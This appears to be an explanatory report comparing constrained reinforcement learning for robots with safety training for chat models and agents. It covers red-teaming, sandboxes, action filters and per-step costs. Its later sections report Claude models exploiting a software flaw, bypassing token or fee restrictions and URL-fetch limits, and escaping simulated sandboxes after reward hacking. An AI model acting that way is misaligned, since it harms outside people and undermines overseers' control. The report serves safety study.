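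Each simplification adds error. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes CPO's estimates as first-order approximations, which match the true return and cost in value and slope at the current policy but can become less accurate as the policy moves away from it. Sampling also adds noise. Point and Car robots in Safety Gym collected 30 episodes per update. If the cost varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 50, the average would have a standard error of about 9, which is large next to a limit of 25. The line search can't fix this, because it checks the step against the same noisy batch.

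Achiam and colleagues allowed for these errors by adding a safety margin to the cost. The margin was the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon. It removed most of the remaining violations in their tests, but the Safety Gym version of CPO did not use it.

CPO's bound would be much tighter for a chat model that answers once, because a new policy faces the same prompts as the old one. Setting γ to zero removes the excess over the cost limit that the bound allows. This would eliminate the largest theoretical obstacle for robots, though sampling error, the simplified update and the cost model's mistakes would remain.

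### Why chat models mostly dropped the goal

Developers of chat models have had little use for a guarantee against violations during training, because no user acts on the harmful answers a model gives then. Labellers may have to read some of those answers, which can be unpleasant.

Harmful answers are even useful in training, which is why Dai and colleagues looked for prompts that produced them. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms without a memory of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. This is a serious defect when training a robot in a factory, but in chat training those events supply examples to learn from. A low cost rate in chat training is therefore not much of an achievement, and could mean that the prompts were too easy.

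The last iterate is what matters, and it has to be safe on the prompts people send after release. The training constraint limits only the average cost over the training prompts. Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 uses a certain trick, and the model's response has a cost of 20. The trick adds only 0.002 to the average cost, too little to noticeably change the multiplier. But an attacker who learns the trick can use it in every prompt, which makes the average cost on that attacker's prompts 20.

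This shift comes from the people writing the prompts, so it would occur even if the cost model had no errors for training to exploit.

### Random layouts and red-teamed prompts

Safety Gym's random layouts prepare robots for new situations. Objects can go almost anywhere, so the robot almost never sees the same layout twice. Ray and colleagues don't keep separate layouts for testing, but they hardly need to. If the robot has an accident in 3% of 1,000 new layouts, we can expect about 3% in future layouts drawn the same way.

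Red-teaming is a more efficient source of difficult cases than random layouts, because red-teamers choose prompts to make the language model fail. Each successful attack exposes a weakness in the current model. Late in training, a robot may pass through hundreds of random layouts without meeting a situation it handles badly.

However, failure rates from red-teaming are harder to interpret. If a model gives harmful answers to 3% of red-teamed prompts, that figure depends on how skilled the red-teamers were and which attacks they tried. It probably overstates the risk from ordinary users, and a more inventive attacker could succeed more often. If the developer trains the model on all of the attacks, none are left for a fair test.

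Each field could use the other's testing method. Safety Gym lets users choose where each kind of object may appear, so engineers could search for layouts that trap a trained robot. Language model developers could generate many random variations of each successful attack and measure how often the model fails on them. This failure rate would have a clear meaning, but only for known kinds of attack.

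Ray and colleagues also suggest a test that changes the task but keeps the safety rules the same. The robot may forget how to be safe while it learns the new task. The same could happen when a company fine-tunes a safe chat model for its own purposes, and adding more layouts or attacks to the original training would not necessarily prevent it.

### Agents that act on real systems

The argument that violations during training harm nobody depends on the model's outputs staying inside the training system. A language model that runs commands, fills in forms and opens websites during training can affect people outside that system.

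Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples of unintended actions by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to avoid limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

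Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. They happened in evaluations and internal use rather than during exploration in reinforcement learning, but they show that a model can affect outsiders before anyone has decided to release it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations.

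More serious incidents had occurred earlier in the year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Cyber tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, so this rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

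The best evidence about training comes from a search described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). After finding four cases in which models had broken into real systems during evaluations, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, and the search found no further cases as severe as those four. An earlier automated search had missed the fourth incident, so this one may have missed some too, but the result suggests that serious violations during training were at least rare.

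Anthropic still treated the possibility of violations during training as urgent. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Most training had resumed by the time of publication, but some environments remained paused. A developer who cared only about the final model would have had less reason to pause training.

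Violations during training can also matter when they harm nobody at the time, because a violation that earns reward becomes more likely. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could cheat. In later tests, where another language model simulated every tool, the trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. So a second purpose of safe exploration for agents is to stop them from learning to break rules for reward. Constraints could help with this only if the cost signal detects the cheating.

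### Which control tools fit agents

A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is the closest thing an agent has to Safety Gym's simulator. If the sandbox stays sealed, mistakes in training affect no one outside it, and the same reasoning applies as for chat models. Anthropic concluded that its evaluations had relied too heavily on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before each evaluation and to have the model try to escape under supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, since agents often look for workarounds when it isn't.

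Realistic sandboxes create a difficulty that a wheeled robot doesn't have, because an agent that trains where attacks are harmless could learn to treat attacks on real systems as harmless too. In the July incidents, evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models may have explained away evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic therefore recommends giving models an instruction, such as not to access the internet, instead of telling them that they have no access.

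Action filters check each action before it takes effect. Some robot filters replace a dangerous command with the nearest one they predict to be safe, for example by turning the wheels slightly less. A command to delete a folder has no obvious nearest safe version, so a filter for agents usually has to block it or ask a person. Anthropic's classifier for evaluations blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a human.

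Even a good filter lets some dangerous actions through. If an agent attempts something dangerous in one of every 1,000 training episodes and the filter catches 99% of attempts, a million episodes will still include about 10 violations. The filter also affects what the agent learns. If blocked actions carry no penalty, the agent may keep trying them, which is dangerous if it later runs without the filter. If they carry a penalty, training may favour dangerous actions that the filter misses. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid rewarding evasion, but the August post doesn't explain how.

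Per-step costs would bring agents closest to the constrained training that robots receive. SafeVLA already uses such costs. For a computer-using agent, a program could check part of each behaviour described in the October report.

| Behaviour | What a program could check | What would need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands through a software flaw | Whether the server is on a list of permitted targets | Whether the command was part of the task |
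| Submitting a sensitive form | Whether the agent sent data to an outside site | Whether the user wanted it sent |
| Reaching data behind a token or fee | Whether the agent used access that nobody had given it | Whether the owner meant to restrict the data |
| Using URL shorteners | Where the short address leads | Very little, if there is a list of permitted sites |

Such costs would identify the action at fault, which a single score at the end of an hour's work can't do. They would need different weights, because an unnecessary page request is much less serious than a deleted database. A limit on the average cost would be a poor choice for irreversible harm. EMCC could be a useful addition for agents that keep trying after a refusal, since it distinguishes twenty forbidden attempts in a row from twenty scattered over many tasks.

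CPO fits agents less well than chat models. An agent's actions determine what it sees next, so the bound again depends on the discount factor, and with γ = 0.999 it permits an excess of about 141,000ε. Rare violations are a bigger practical problem. If one episode in 10,000 contains a violation, a batch of 500 episodes has a 95% chance of containing none. The measured cost and its gradient are then both zero, so the batch gives neither CPO nor a multiplier any information about how to avoid violations.

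Ray and colleagues suggest algorithms that reuse past experience or learn a model of the world, so that a robot doesn't have to repeat an accident to learn from it. A developer could similarly replay stored violations, or use another language model to simulate the agent's tools, as Anthropic did in its tests. An agent also starts from a pretrained model, so the developer can measure in a sandbox how often that model breaks the rules before letting it act on anything real.
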